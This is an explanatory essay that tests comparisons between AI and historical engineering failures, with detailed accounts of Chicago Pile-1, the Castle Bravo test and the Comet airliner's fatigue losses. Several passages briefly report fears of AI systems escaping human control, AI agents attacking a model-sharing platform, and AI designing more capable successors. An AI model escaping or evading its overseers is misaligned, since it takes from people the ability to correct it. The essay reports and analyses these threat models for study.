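# Comparing AI with engineered products that had hidden hazards: past failures and what they show

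## What is claimed when AI is compared with past engineering failures

People who argue about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with older technologies that failed. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, did so in a 2026 interview with the British programme Channel 4 News. He likened an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in the United States. AI agents are systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. According to Dir.bg's *Кръстникът на AI* ("The Godfather of AI"), a Bulgarian report of the interview, Hinton added that AI has not yet had its Chernobyl, that it will have one, and that people may then come to their senses.

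Others compare AI with different disasters. The essay *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025) anticipates an AI accident as public as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, uses the Hindenburg, the hydrogen airship that burned in 1937. Many other comparisons don't involve engineering disasters. In *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas surveyed 55 analogies for AI, including the brain and electricity. Whether a comparison is good depends on what the speaker infers from it, and speakers often don't state this.

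### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy goes from a known case, the source case, to a less known one, the target case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its form roughly as follows:

1. The source S and the target T share certain known features, P.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So T has Q as well, or something similar to Q.

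An argument from analogy does not make its conclusion certain, and the support it gives varies enormously. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for the two have the same mathematical form. A much weaker example is Thomas Reid's argument in 1785 that other planets may have inhabitants, since they circle the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does. In his review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran remarks that people typically use analogies in fields they do not yet understand well enough for more definitive arguments. AI is such a field, which helps explain why comparisons with past engineering failures are so common and why they need care.

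A speaker who compares AI with a past engineering failure may conclude that a similar failure is probable to some degree, or only that the possibility deserves investigation. Joseph Priestley drew the weaker kind of conclusion about electricity in 1769. Gravity vanishes inside a hollow shell of uniform density, and electrical influence vanishes inside a hollow charged shell, so he suggested that the electric force might weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does. His argument picked out one hypothesis from many as worth testing, without estimating how likely it was to be true. Similarly, the claim that "an AI Chernobyl is worth guarding against" needs much less support from the comparison than the claim that "an AI Chernobyl is likely".

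Counting similarities is a poor way to assess an analogy, because similarities are easy to find. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. But the philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments: everything stands in the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. These similarities give us no reason to infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour often do.

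Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test in a 1966 book. She set the source and the target side by side in two columns. Horizontal relations are resemblances between paired items across the columns, and vertical relations connect items within a column. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes these vertical relations as causal. Hesse's causal condition is that, within the source, the shared features must be causally connected with the feature that the speaker wants to carry over to the target. She also required that the target not be known to lack any essential property of the source. Physicists had built a theory of heat conduction on an analogy with fluid flow, and in her view the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

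Her test is arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them the colour of its light and its crooked path, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, yet his guess was reasonable, and he asked for an experiment to settle it. Paul Bartha, whose 2010 book is the subject of Easwaran's review, therefore loosened the requirement. On his account a good analogical argument meets two conditions:

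- Prior association: in the source case there is a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. It may be causal, but it may also be functional or a mathematical proof.
- Potential for generalisation: there is reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical disanalogy stands in the way. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion.

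In engineering failures the connection is nearly always causal, so Hesse's and Bartha's accounts lead to the same working rule, that the features AI shares with a past case must be the ones that produced the failure.

Some British liability cases show how a single critical disanalogy can outweigh the similarities between two cases. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable for the illness of a woman who had drunk ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. It reasoned that a careless maker could foresee such harm and that the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair had caused a lift to collapse, although lifts and soft drinks have little in common. Another court declined to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew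 of its defects.

Differences do not always weaken an argument from analogy. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. This argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for present-day Mars, even though ancient Mars was warmer and less like Antarctica, because cold works against life. Someone who finds a difference between AI and a reactor still has to work out whether it strengthens or weakens the argument. John Norton, another philosopher in this debate, doubts that any general rule can settle this. He argues that whether an analogy holds depends on particular facts about the target, which people must establish case by case.

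### The vocabulary of hazards

A household cable drum, an extension lead on a plastic reel, can introduce the terms needed to describe engineering failures. Suppose someone runs an electric heater from the drum and leaves most of the cable on the reel. The current warms the cable. A cable stretched across the floor releases this heat into the air, but the inner turns on the reel cannot.

- A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has yet followed. The coiled cable under a heavy load is a hazard even on the evenings when the owner switches the heater off before anything melts.
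- A hidden hazard is one that the people using a product do not know of. Its designers may or may not know of it. Here they do: manufacturers commonly print a lower limit for the coiled cable on the drum, and the owner has not read it.
- A failure mode is a particular way in which a product stops doing what it should or does harm. The insulation softens, the wires touch, and the drum catches fire. A broken switch that leaves the drum dead is another failure mode, and a harmless one.
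- A design assumption is something that the designers took to be true of the product, its users or its surroundings, and on which its safety rests. In this case they assumed that people unwind the cable before they plug in a heater.
- The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which the designers made and tested the product: so much current with the cable out, less with the cable coiled, in a dry room.

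A fire of this sort results from one failure mode, but some accidents arise from interactions within a complex, tightly coupled system. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accident" for these.

The drum is also a test case for the rule about causes. Someone who learns about its hazard might wonder what else in the house could overheat.

| | Coiled cable drum (source) | Garden hose on a reel | Phone charging under a pillow |
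|---|---|---|---|
| Long flexible line on a plastic reel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owner winds it back with a crank | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electric current produces heat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Something traps the heat | Yes | No heat to trap | Yes |
| Conclusion about overheating | It can overheat | No support | It may overheat too |

The hose failure looks like the drum failure but has none of the same causes. The phone failure is a far better analogy for a worried owner because it does have the same causes, though it has little else in common with the drum failure.

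### Five claims that speakers make

Speakers use past engineering failures in support of at least five claims about AI:

1. Experts can miss a hazard: competent people have approved products that could do harm in ways they had not foreseen, and the people who build AI could do so too.
2. A less understood technology will fail more: if engineers who understood their product well still failed, developers who understand theirs less will fail more often or worse.
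3. The same technical mechanism is at work: something in the way the older machine went wrong recurs in AI systems.
4. The same organisational mechanism is at work: the pressures and habits that led a company or an agency into disaster are present in AI companies.
5. The public will react in the same way: an AI disaster will change opinion, markets or law as the earlier disaster did.

The first claim is close to the usual view in safety engineering. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) places AI within that discipline, draws general lessons from aeroplanes and nuclear power plants, and discusses "black swans", events that are essentially unpredictable.

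Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, has made the starkest version of the second claim. In a 2023 Bloomberg video series, he recalled that early nuclear weapons scientists worried about the effects of their work and did many calculations, with enormous error margins. The Messenger's *AI Doomsday Is a Real and Present Danger, Expert Says* quotes him as saying that with AI "there's no design for safety, no calculation that tells us we're safe".

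The Challenger essay seems to draw a technical parallel in its discussion of medicine. It cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients overdoses, as a precedent for AI in medical devices. Wooldridge's criticism, by contrast, is mostly about organisations. The News International's *Could global AI race end in 'Hindenburg-style disaster'?* reports his view that AI is a promising technology with too little rigorous testing, and that "the commercial pressure behind it is unbearable". One could make the same criticism of a drug or a bridge, because it does not depend on how the technology works.

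On the fifth claim, the speakers expect a public reaction but disagree about what it will be. Wooldridge, whom Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* also quotes, says the Hindenburg "destroyed global interest in airships" and that the same could happen to AI. Hinton hopes the reaction will be closer to an awakening. The Challenger essay describes an event that forces a complete rethinking of safety standards, after which the technology would presumably continue.

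Bartha's first condition requires different evidence from the source case depending on the claim. One well-documented instance is enough to show that experts can miss a hazard. The claim about less understood technologies requires a connection between understanding and failure that holds across many technologies. A technical parallel requires a matching chain of causes inside the machine, and an organisational parallel requires one among the people around it. A claim about public reaction depends on the record of what people did after the failure, and the technical cause matters little.

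### How a trained model differs from a designed part

Comparisons between AI and earlier engineered products have to account for the unusual way AI systems are developed. An engineer who designs a bracket chooses its material and dimensions, calculates the load it must bear, and records the result in a drawing. Similarly, a programmer writing conventional software may write a rule that makes a mail filter block every message that contains a certain phrase and comes from an unknown sender, and anyone who wonders why a message disappeared can look for the line responsible. Developers of a trained model do not write its rules line by line. They choose a general mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, then collect examples and set a measure of success. A training program changes the parameters in small steps so that the model scores better on that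 measure. For a mail filter, the examples might be messages that people have marked as spam or as wanted. For a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, they are mainly text, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. The resulting behaviour is spread over the parameters, and the developers discover much of it by testing the finished model.

Some of the vocabulary above is hard to apply to a trained model. Investigators can compare a broken bracket with its design drawing, but no drawing specifies a model's response to each input, so even its developers only partly know its operating envelope. According to The News International, Wooldridge uses the term "jagged capabilities" to describe how models do some tasks well and others poorly. A model can also leave its envelope without any visible sign when conditions in use differ from those in training and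 testing, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

The difference between AI and older engineered products is one of degree. Engineers choose a metal without specifying how every piece will crack after years of strain, and like AI developers, they find out by testing. An AI product also contains a good deal of ordinary software around the model, such as filters and the permissions that determine which files an agent may open. When an AI product does harm, the fault may lie in one of these designed parts, and then the older cases apply fairly directly.

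### Which past failures serve as source cases

A source case is useful here if it has been investigated well enough that the link between cause and harm does not depend on the word of someone arguing about AI. It should also add a distinct mechanism, and people should have used it in arguments about AI or plausibly be able to. The cases that meet these criteria are the first nuclear reactor, a hydrogen bomb test, the Comet airliner, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, the Ariane 5 rocket, the space shuttle Challenger, Chernobyl, the Boeing 737 MAX, and asbestos. The reactor is the only one that worked as its builders had predicted, and it is included for contrast with the bomb.

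The Hindenburg, though famous, does not meet the criteria, because its builders and crew knew that hydrogen burns. Its case may be useful for understanding public reactions but says little about hidden hazards. The first criterion has the drawback of favouring disasters, since governments set up inquiries after people have died and hardly ever into a product whose hidden hazard somebody found in time. The cases can therefore show how such failures come about, but not how often they happen.

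## Chicago Pile-1 and Castle Bravo: predicting a reaction before running it

On 2 December 1942, a group led by the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, and it behaved as he had predicted. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and it released about two and a half times the energy its designers expected. Outstanding physicists worked on both projects and relied heavily on calculation, because finding mistakes by trial and error would have been dangerous. In arguments about AI, people cite the pile as an example of adequate understanding and Bravo to show what experts can miss.

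### How a chain reaction grows

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.99, then 1,000 fissions lead to 990, those lead to about 980, and the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady and is called critical. If k is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially.

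The speed of growth also depends on how long a generation lasts. More than 99 percent of the neutrons from fission are "prompt", meaning they appear almost instantly. Suppose a generation of prompt neutrons takes a thousandth of a second. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006. If all its neutrons had been prompt, the reaction would have doubled in about 1,155 generations, or a little over a second, which is too fast for anyone to control by hand.

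The reaction in the pile grew much more slowly because some fragments of split nuclei emit neutrons seconds after the fission, and a few take about a minute. These delayed neutrons make up about 0.65 percent of all neutrons from uranium fission, by the usual modern figure. Without them, a k of 1.0006 drops to 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994. Because this is below 1, the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the reaction alone, and the delayed ones limit how fast it grows.

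This protection ends when k is about 0.65 percent above 1. The prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction on their own, which is called prompt criticality. Beyond that point, the number of neutrons doubles in a small fraction of a second, according to the declassified report *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*. A very small increase in k can therefore turn a reaction that people can control into a runaway one.

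Fermi's colleagues had measured the delayed neutrons before they built the pile. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes a May 1942 experiment in which physicists bombarded uranium with neutrons, switched off the source and counted the neutrons that kept coming. They found that 1.0 percent, give or take 0.2, arrived at least a hundredth of a second late. The modern figure is somewhat lower, so the real margin was narrower than their measurement indicated.

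### How Fermi's group found the critical point

The pile was a lattice of uranium lumps in graphite, which slows neutrons and makes further fissions more likely. It stood in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, it had no radiation shielding and no cooling system. The group had already built thirty piles, all too small to sustain a reaction, to measure how the materials behaved.

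The builders added graphite and uranium layer by layer, and they needed to know where the critical point lay before they reached it. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) explains their method. Uranium emits a few neutrons by itself, and the pile multiplied these. Every night the group left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading. If k for the lattice had been exactly 1, the result would have stayed constant as the pile grew. Instead it kept falling, and they knew that it would reach zero at the critical point, where the reading would have no upper limit.

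| Layer | Foil count per minute | Radius squared divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| about 56 | no limit | 0 |

The middle column alone shows a number rising faster and faster, but not where the danger began. The right-hand column approaches zero at about layer 56, and the builders stopped at layer 57. As a precaution, they kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, in the pile during the later stages and removed them once a day to take a measurement.

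Fermi's predictions were good but not exact. He concluded that the small piles had led the group to underestimate the multiplication factor by about 0.003 or 0.004, roughly half the distance between criticality and prompt criticality. The pile became critical before the builders had completed the planned sphere. Theory protected them partly because it gave them something to measure during construction. If they had trusted the earlier values and built to the plan without measuring, they could have passed the critical point without knowing it.

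On the day of the test, the physicist George Weil pulled out the last control rod in steps. The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) recounts how Fermi predicted where the recording pen would settle after each step. In the afternoon he announced that the trace would keep climbing after the next pull, and it did. The pile reached about half a watt.

Accounts differ on how fast the intensity of Chicago Pile-1's reaction grew and for how long. In a popular retelling, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which is 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase. The Department of Energy also gives 28 minutes, but in an account published by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi ordered the shutdown after less than five. Fermi wrote that the intensity doubled about every minute with all the cadmium out. The figure of 16,000 is therefore best taken as a worked example of exponential growth.

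### Was it understanding that kept the pile safe?

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky tell this story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They emphasize how careless the experiment looks today. School dropouts waiting to be drafted into the military stacked the bricks, with no inspectors or thick rulebooks. Arthur Compton, who ran the project in Chicago, avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. Soares and Yudkowsky think the pile did no harm because Fermi knew the laws that governed it and knew where to stop. They argue that if nobody had understood the bricks, certified operators and a safety handbook would have been of little use. They conclude that people are very far from being able to model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model the pile.

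The pile had good physical protections. Any one of several cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. Magnets held two safety rods outside the pile and released them if the intensity passed a set limit. Norman Hilberry stood on the balcony with an axe, ready to cut a rope and drop another rod, and three men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it. An automatic rod went into the pile during the morning because someone had set its limit too low. By Fermi's account, an automatic device also ended the first successful run, though according to the Department of Energy, he gave the order to stop it.

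Soares and Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because they object to procedures that are only for show, and these devices worked. The devices also depended on the theory. The group used cadmium because they knew it absorbs neutrons, and a man with an axe is only useful if the reaction takes minutes to get out of control. Even so, Fermi's group combined the theory with measurements and several independent ways to stop the reaction if the theory proved wrong, rather than risk a city on a calculation alone.

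The paper also concedes that Fermi could have been wrong and an unknown effect at higher intensity might have contaminated part of Chicago. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission called the experiment a "gamble". Its success could reflect excellent understanding, or good understanding and some luck.

### The reaction that Bravo's designers left out

Bravo's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. According to Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), the designers believed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion and that lithium-7 would be inert. Instead, lithium-7 turned into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, far faster than they had expected, and the yield was 15 megatons, the energy of 15 million tons of TNT.

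Retellings agree that the actual yield was 15 megatons, but they disagree about the size of the error because they start from different predictions. Nielsen gives an expected yield of 6 megatons, which makes the actual yield 2.5 times as large. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at roughly 5 to 6 megatons, which gives a ratio between 2.5 and 3. Soares and Yudkowsky write "three times".

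In *Castle Bravo*, the most detailed history of the test, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) agree with the usual account that the yield was much larger than the best estimate, but deny that it came as a total surprise. The task force that ran the test had asked the designers to calculate an upper limit, and the actual yield of 15 megatons fell within it. The designers had sent the limit to the task force's scientists on 18 February, describing a yield that high as unexpected but something to allow for in safety planning. The task force protected equipment against the most probable yield and people against the largest possible one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, was more cautious still and set the distances for aircraft using his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

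It did not protect people from the fallout. Radioactive debris reached several inhabited atolls within hours, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses. The task force had to evacuate Rongelap, Utirik and Rongerik, where American servicemen were stationed. The fallout also sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Fortunate Dragon. Nielsen gives a graver account, in which more than a thousand people were seriously exposed and many died, though the number of deaths is disputed. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, and Ristvet for a defence agency, so their organisations had a stake in how people remember the test.

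Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would not have been safe even if the designers had been right about lithium-7. A later test in the series, Union, yielded 7 megatons and produced a cloud about as high and wide as Bravo's, and every test in the series at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap. Kunkle and Ristvet point instead to the location of the explosion. Bravo exploded on a reef, so its cloud carried more heavy coral debris, which falls to the ground quickly. The wind forecast was off by about 10 degrees, a normal error that happened to be in the wrong direction. The task force's rules required inhabited islands to be outside the sector where it expected dangerous fallout, but the fallout reached them.

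If this is right, the famous mistake about lithium made the contamination worse but was not its main cause. Bravo is still an excellent example of experts missing a physical effect, but a weaker example of the missed effect causing the harm. The argument that unknown physics poisoned the islands combines two failures, one in predicting the explosion and one in predicting where its debris would land.

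### Dangers latent in nature

Nielsen describes Bravo as an example of a deadly possibility "latent in nature" that outstanding scientists failed to anticipate. He puts asbestos, leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT in the same class, because their inventors meant to help people and the harm became clear only later. He worries that a superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, would speed up science and uncover such possibilities much faster than institutions can prepare for them. Some might be what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity.

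Nielsen's comparison differs from Soares and Yudkowsky's. They compare the pile's physics with the workings of an AI system, and fear that nobody can predict what the system will do. Nielsen uses Bravo as an example of a hazard hidden in the physical world, and sees AI as the means of finding such hazards. Predicting a model's behaviour perfectly would address much of Soares and Yudkowsky's concern but not Nielsen's, since a fully obedient model could still help someone discover a dangerous technology. He also takes seriously the possibility of an AI system escaping human control, but treats it as a special case of this broader problem.

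Nielsen also gives an example that counts against distrusting experts in general. Physicists had asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and burn the whole planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 summary of the calculations by three Manhattan Project scientists. For a fire to spread, the fusion of nitrogen nuclei would have to heat the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. The scientists found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion heated it at any temperature. Where they lacked data, they assumed the more dangerous value, though they still recommended further work. The atmosphere did not ignite in the 1954 test or in any other.

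These calculations had different aims, which may help explain why one succeeded and the other failed. To rule out ignition, the physicists only had to show that one quantity stayed below another, so they could safely exaggerate the danger. Bravo's designers needed an actual number for the yield, and theirs was too low because they left out one reaction. Their upper limit, also a cautious bound, was high enough to include the actual yield. These cases therefore give more reason to trust a pessimistic calculation than a best estimate, though a pessimistic calculation can still fail if nobody thinks of the process that matters.

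Another reply is that Bravo was itself a test. Kunkle and Ristvet stress that the device was an experiment to gather data for later designs, and that the task force chose a land site because it needed extensive measurements. It is better to find an error in a test than in use, and the results did change later plans, since the organisers cancelled another large device that Bravo's success had made obsolete. But a test is only a safeguard if its failure is tolerable. For the people of Rongelap it was not, and those who fear that advanced AI could escape control expect that a failed test of such a system might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

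A single large error also doesn't show how often experts are wrong, since people remember Bravo because it went wrong and forget many predictions that were right.

### Theory as protection, and what exists for AI

Bravo supports the first claim in the previous section, that experts can miss a hazard. Soares and Yudkowsky need the second, that a technology will fail more if its makers understand it less. Chicago Pile-1 and Bravo are weak evidence for that claim, because Bravo's designers understood nuclear physics very well, and better than anyone had in 1942. The two groups differed in how closely they had approached the conditions of their final experiment. Fermi had data from thirty small piles and from nearly every stage of construction, and he stopped at half a watt, whereas Bravo's designers had to predict a full explosion in one step.

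People also use some technologies safely without a deep theory of how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, relying on experience with patients. Soares and Yudkowsky would probably answer that this works only when mistakes are small enough to learn from. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad the first serious AI failure would be, which we can't determine from Chicago Pile-1 or Castle Bravo.

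AI developers in 2026 have some theory to work from. Before training a larger model, they use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of earlier models, to forecast how accurately it will predict text. These curves don't show whether the model will mislead a user or what it will do with access to a company's files. Researchers can also trace some of the computation inside a trained model and link parts of it to particular behaviours, but no accepted theory yet lets them use this to predict how the model will act in an untested situation. Developers test models at successive stages, much as Fermi's group took daily readings, but they have no quantity like k whose value marks where the danger begins.

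People disagree about whether AI has any such boundary. Soares and Yudkowsky include a dialogue in which one speaker refuses to worry because scientists cannot agree on how many bricks would be dangerous. The other replies that not knowing the threshold is a reason to stop adding bricks. That is sound advice for a pile, because neutrons multiply and a threshold must exist. Anyone applying the argument to AI first has to show that a comparable self-reinforcing process is at work, such as AI systems designing more capable successors, and that it would happen faster than people could respond.

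## The Comet airliner: a strength test that misled its designers

Castle Bravo's designers had to predict a full explosion in one step. The British company de Havilland had an advantage with the Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, because it could test the structure on the ground before anyone relied on it. The company tested the cabin to a higher pressure than the rules required. Even so, two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Nobody suspected the cabin after the first loss, partly because it had done so well in the tests.

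The Comet entered service on 2 May 1952. For its jet engines to be economical, it had to be light and cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. The air there is too thin for passengers, so the aircraft kept its cabin at a higher pressure than the air outside. The difference, which engineers called P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50 percent more than in other airliners. Each flight stretched the cabin once and then let it relax. De Havilland expected the cabin to last 10,000 flights, or about ten years.

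### Why repeated loads break metal

Metal can break under a load it has already carried safely many times. Engineers call this fatigue. Each application of the load can start or lengthen a tiny crack, until the remaining metal is too weak to hold. *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), the report of the public inquiry, gives the general rule that metal breaks after fewer applications the closer the stress comes to the level that would break it at once. Steel can bear repeated loads indefinitely if the stress is low enough, but aluminium alloys like the Comet's skin generally can't.

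In a plain cylinder under pressure, the stress around the circumference equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the skin. A thin skin saves weight but raises the stress. A window raises it further, because the force that the missing metal would have carried has to go around the opening, which creates a stress concentration at the edge. When a wide sheet with a small round hole is pulled from two opposite ends, the stress at the sides of the hole is three times the stress far from it. Tight corners produce higher peak stresses, and a rivet hole near a window corner multiplies a stress that is already high.

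De Havilland calculated an average stress of 28,000 psi over two or three inches of skin near the corners of the Comet's windows, less than half the 65,000 psi that would break the alloy. The company did not trust any method of calculating the peak stress at the edge of the window, and preferred to rely on tests.

### The losses off Elba and Naples

On 10 January 1954, the Comet G-ALYP, or "Yoke Peter", left Rome for London. About 20 minutes later, as it climbed through roughly 27,000 feet, its radio went dead in the middle of a message. It fell into the sea near the island of Elba, and all 35 people on board died. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), immediately suspended its Comet passenger services.

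A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set technical requirements for British civil aircraft, reviewed the possible causes. It considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings, because gusts load a wing far more often than pressure loads a cabin. De Havilland's designers also thought that any doubt about the cabin had been removed by a test section that withstood 18,000 pressurisations. The committee concluded that fire was the most likely cause. BOAC then modified its Comets, in the words of the Board's chairman, "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", and flights resumed on 23 March.

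Sixteen days later, G-ALYY, or "Yoke Yoke", crashed near Naples on its way from Rome to Cairo, killing all 21 people on board. Like Yoke Peter, it was nearing the top of its climb. The government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

Yoke Yoke's wreckage lay more than 3,000 feet down, out of reach, but Yoke Peter's lay at 420 to 600 feet. The Royal Navy searched the sea bed with television cameras and had recovered about 70 percent of the aircraft by the end of August. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre at Farnborough, pieced the wreckage together and found that parts of the cabin had left paint and scratches on the wings. The pattern could only have formed while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had burst first. The investigators also launched wooden models that broke up at the suspected place, and the fragments fell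 much as the real ones had. They then extended the search back along the flight path, where an Italian fishing boat brought up the piece of cabin roof in which the break had begun.

### The tank at Farnborough

Meanwhile, the RAE's director, Sir Arnold Hall, had ordered a fatigue test of a complete cabin. His staff enclosed the cabin of another Comet, G-ALYU or "Yoke Uncle", in a large tank and filled both with water. They then pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight, while bending the wings to imitate gusts. Water hardly compresses, so a rupture would be mild and leave its starting point visible. With air, the cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. According to a newsreel commentary kept by Learning on Screen, the test compressed three hours of flying into five minutes.

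Yoke Uncle had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. After the equivalent of 1,830 more in the water tank, its cabin split from the corner of an escape-hatch window. Algae from the water had discoloured part of the crack, which showed that the crack had been open for several pressurisations before it spread. Percy Walker, who headed the RAE's structures department, estimated that the total of 3,060 might correspond to about 2,500 flights in service, because the tank did not reproduce engine vibration and some other loads.

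| Cabin | Highest pressure applied | Pressurisations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoke Yoke | 1⅓ P | 900 | Lost near Naples, cause not established |
| Yoke Peter | 1⅓ P | 1,290 | Burst near Elba from fatigue |
| Yoke Uncle | 1⅓ P | 3,060 | Failed in the tank from fatigue |
| De Havilland's test section | 2 P | 18,000 | Failed on the ground from fatigue |

The three aircraft had very different lives, but this is normal for fatigue. Among highly stressed structures built to the same drawings, the longest life is typically at least nine times the shortest, and here the ratio was a little over three. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, still thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail after about 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a fair average. However, he could not name another cause, and he agreed that ruling out every alternative would make fatigue the most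 probable one. The Court of Inquiry concluded that fatigue had destroyed Yoke Peter. For Yoke Yoke it said only that the same cause was "at least possible", so the 900 flights that aircraft made may not be a fatigue life.

### Why de Havilland's test section lasted so long

During the Comet's design, British rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓ times its working pressure (P). De Havilland tested the front 26 feet of a Comet cabin to 2P. The company and the Air Registration Board wrongly believed that a cabin undamaged at 2P would never fail from fatigue at P.

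In 1952 and 1953 the authorities began to draft fatigue requirements for cabins. De Havilland responded in July 1953, when Comets had been carrying passengers for over a year. It took the same test section and applied the normal working pressure, P, about 16,000 times. The section had already been pressurised some 2,000 times during the design stage, which brought the total to the well-known figure of 18,000. The skin failed at the corner of a window after nearly twice the planned life.

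After Yoke Uncle failed, the RAE attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near its window corners. From their readings it estimated a peak stress of 43,000 psi at the normal pressure. De Havilland objected that the same spot in its test section would then have reached 86,000 psi at 2 P, far above the breaking stress, and the section had not broken. The explanation for this also shows why the fatigue test was misleading:

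1. As the pressure rose towards 2 P, the metal at the edges of the holes reached its elastic limit and began to stretch permanently. Its stress stopped rising in proportion to the pressure, so it never got near 86,000 psi.
2. When de Havilland released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back to its original size. The stretched metal was now slightly too large for its place, and the skin around it squeezed it.
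3. At the next pressurisation, the pull first had to undo this squeeze. If the squeeze amounted to 20,000 psi, for example, the peak at P would have been 23,000 psi instead of 43,000.
4. Fatigue life rises steeply as the peak stress falls, so the test section could now withstand many more pressurisations than a new cabin.
5. No Comet in service had been through 2 P, so none had this protection.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls this process cold-working. It also makes a single overload a poor test for fatigue. Ductile metal evens out its highest stresses by stretching, so a cabin can pass a strength test despite the stress peaks that will crack it after a thousand flights. De Havilland made matters worse by cautiously testing beyond the required 1⅓ P, which made its test section less like the aircraft it sold.

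Robert Harper, the company's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that the earlier loading might have lengthened the section's life, but thought that 18,000 pressurisations left an ample margin for this. The Court considered his conclusion reasonable given what was known at the time, and found nobody negligent.

The overload may not explain the whole difference. The FAA attributes the section's long life "in large part" to it, while the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report calls it "at any rate a partial explanation". The stiff bulkhead that closed the open end of the test section was close to the windows and may have changed the stresses there. The specimen may also have been unusually durable, which a test of only one specimen could not show. The Air Registration Board had tried to allow for such variation in its draft rule of June 1953, which called for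 15,000 loadings at 1⅓ P, but de Havilland used the working pressure. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not previously undergone strength tests.

### The square-window story

The Comet's passenger windows were rectangles with rounded corners. A test report quoted in *Comet Metal Fatigue*, a thread on a pilots' forum, gives their size as 16.6 by 14 inches, with a corner radius of 3 inches. In the popular account, however, the Comet crashed because it had square windows. Plane & Pilot's *Why Did The de Havilland Comet Jet Airliner Keep Crashing?*, for example, blames metal fatigue made worse by a "square window design".

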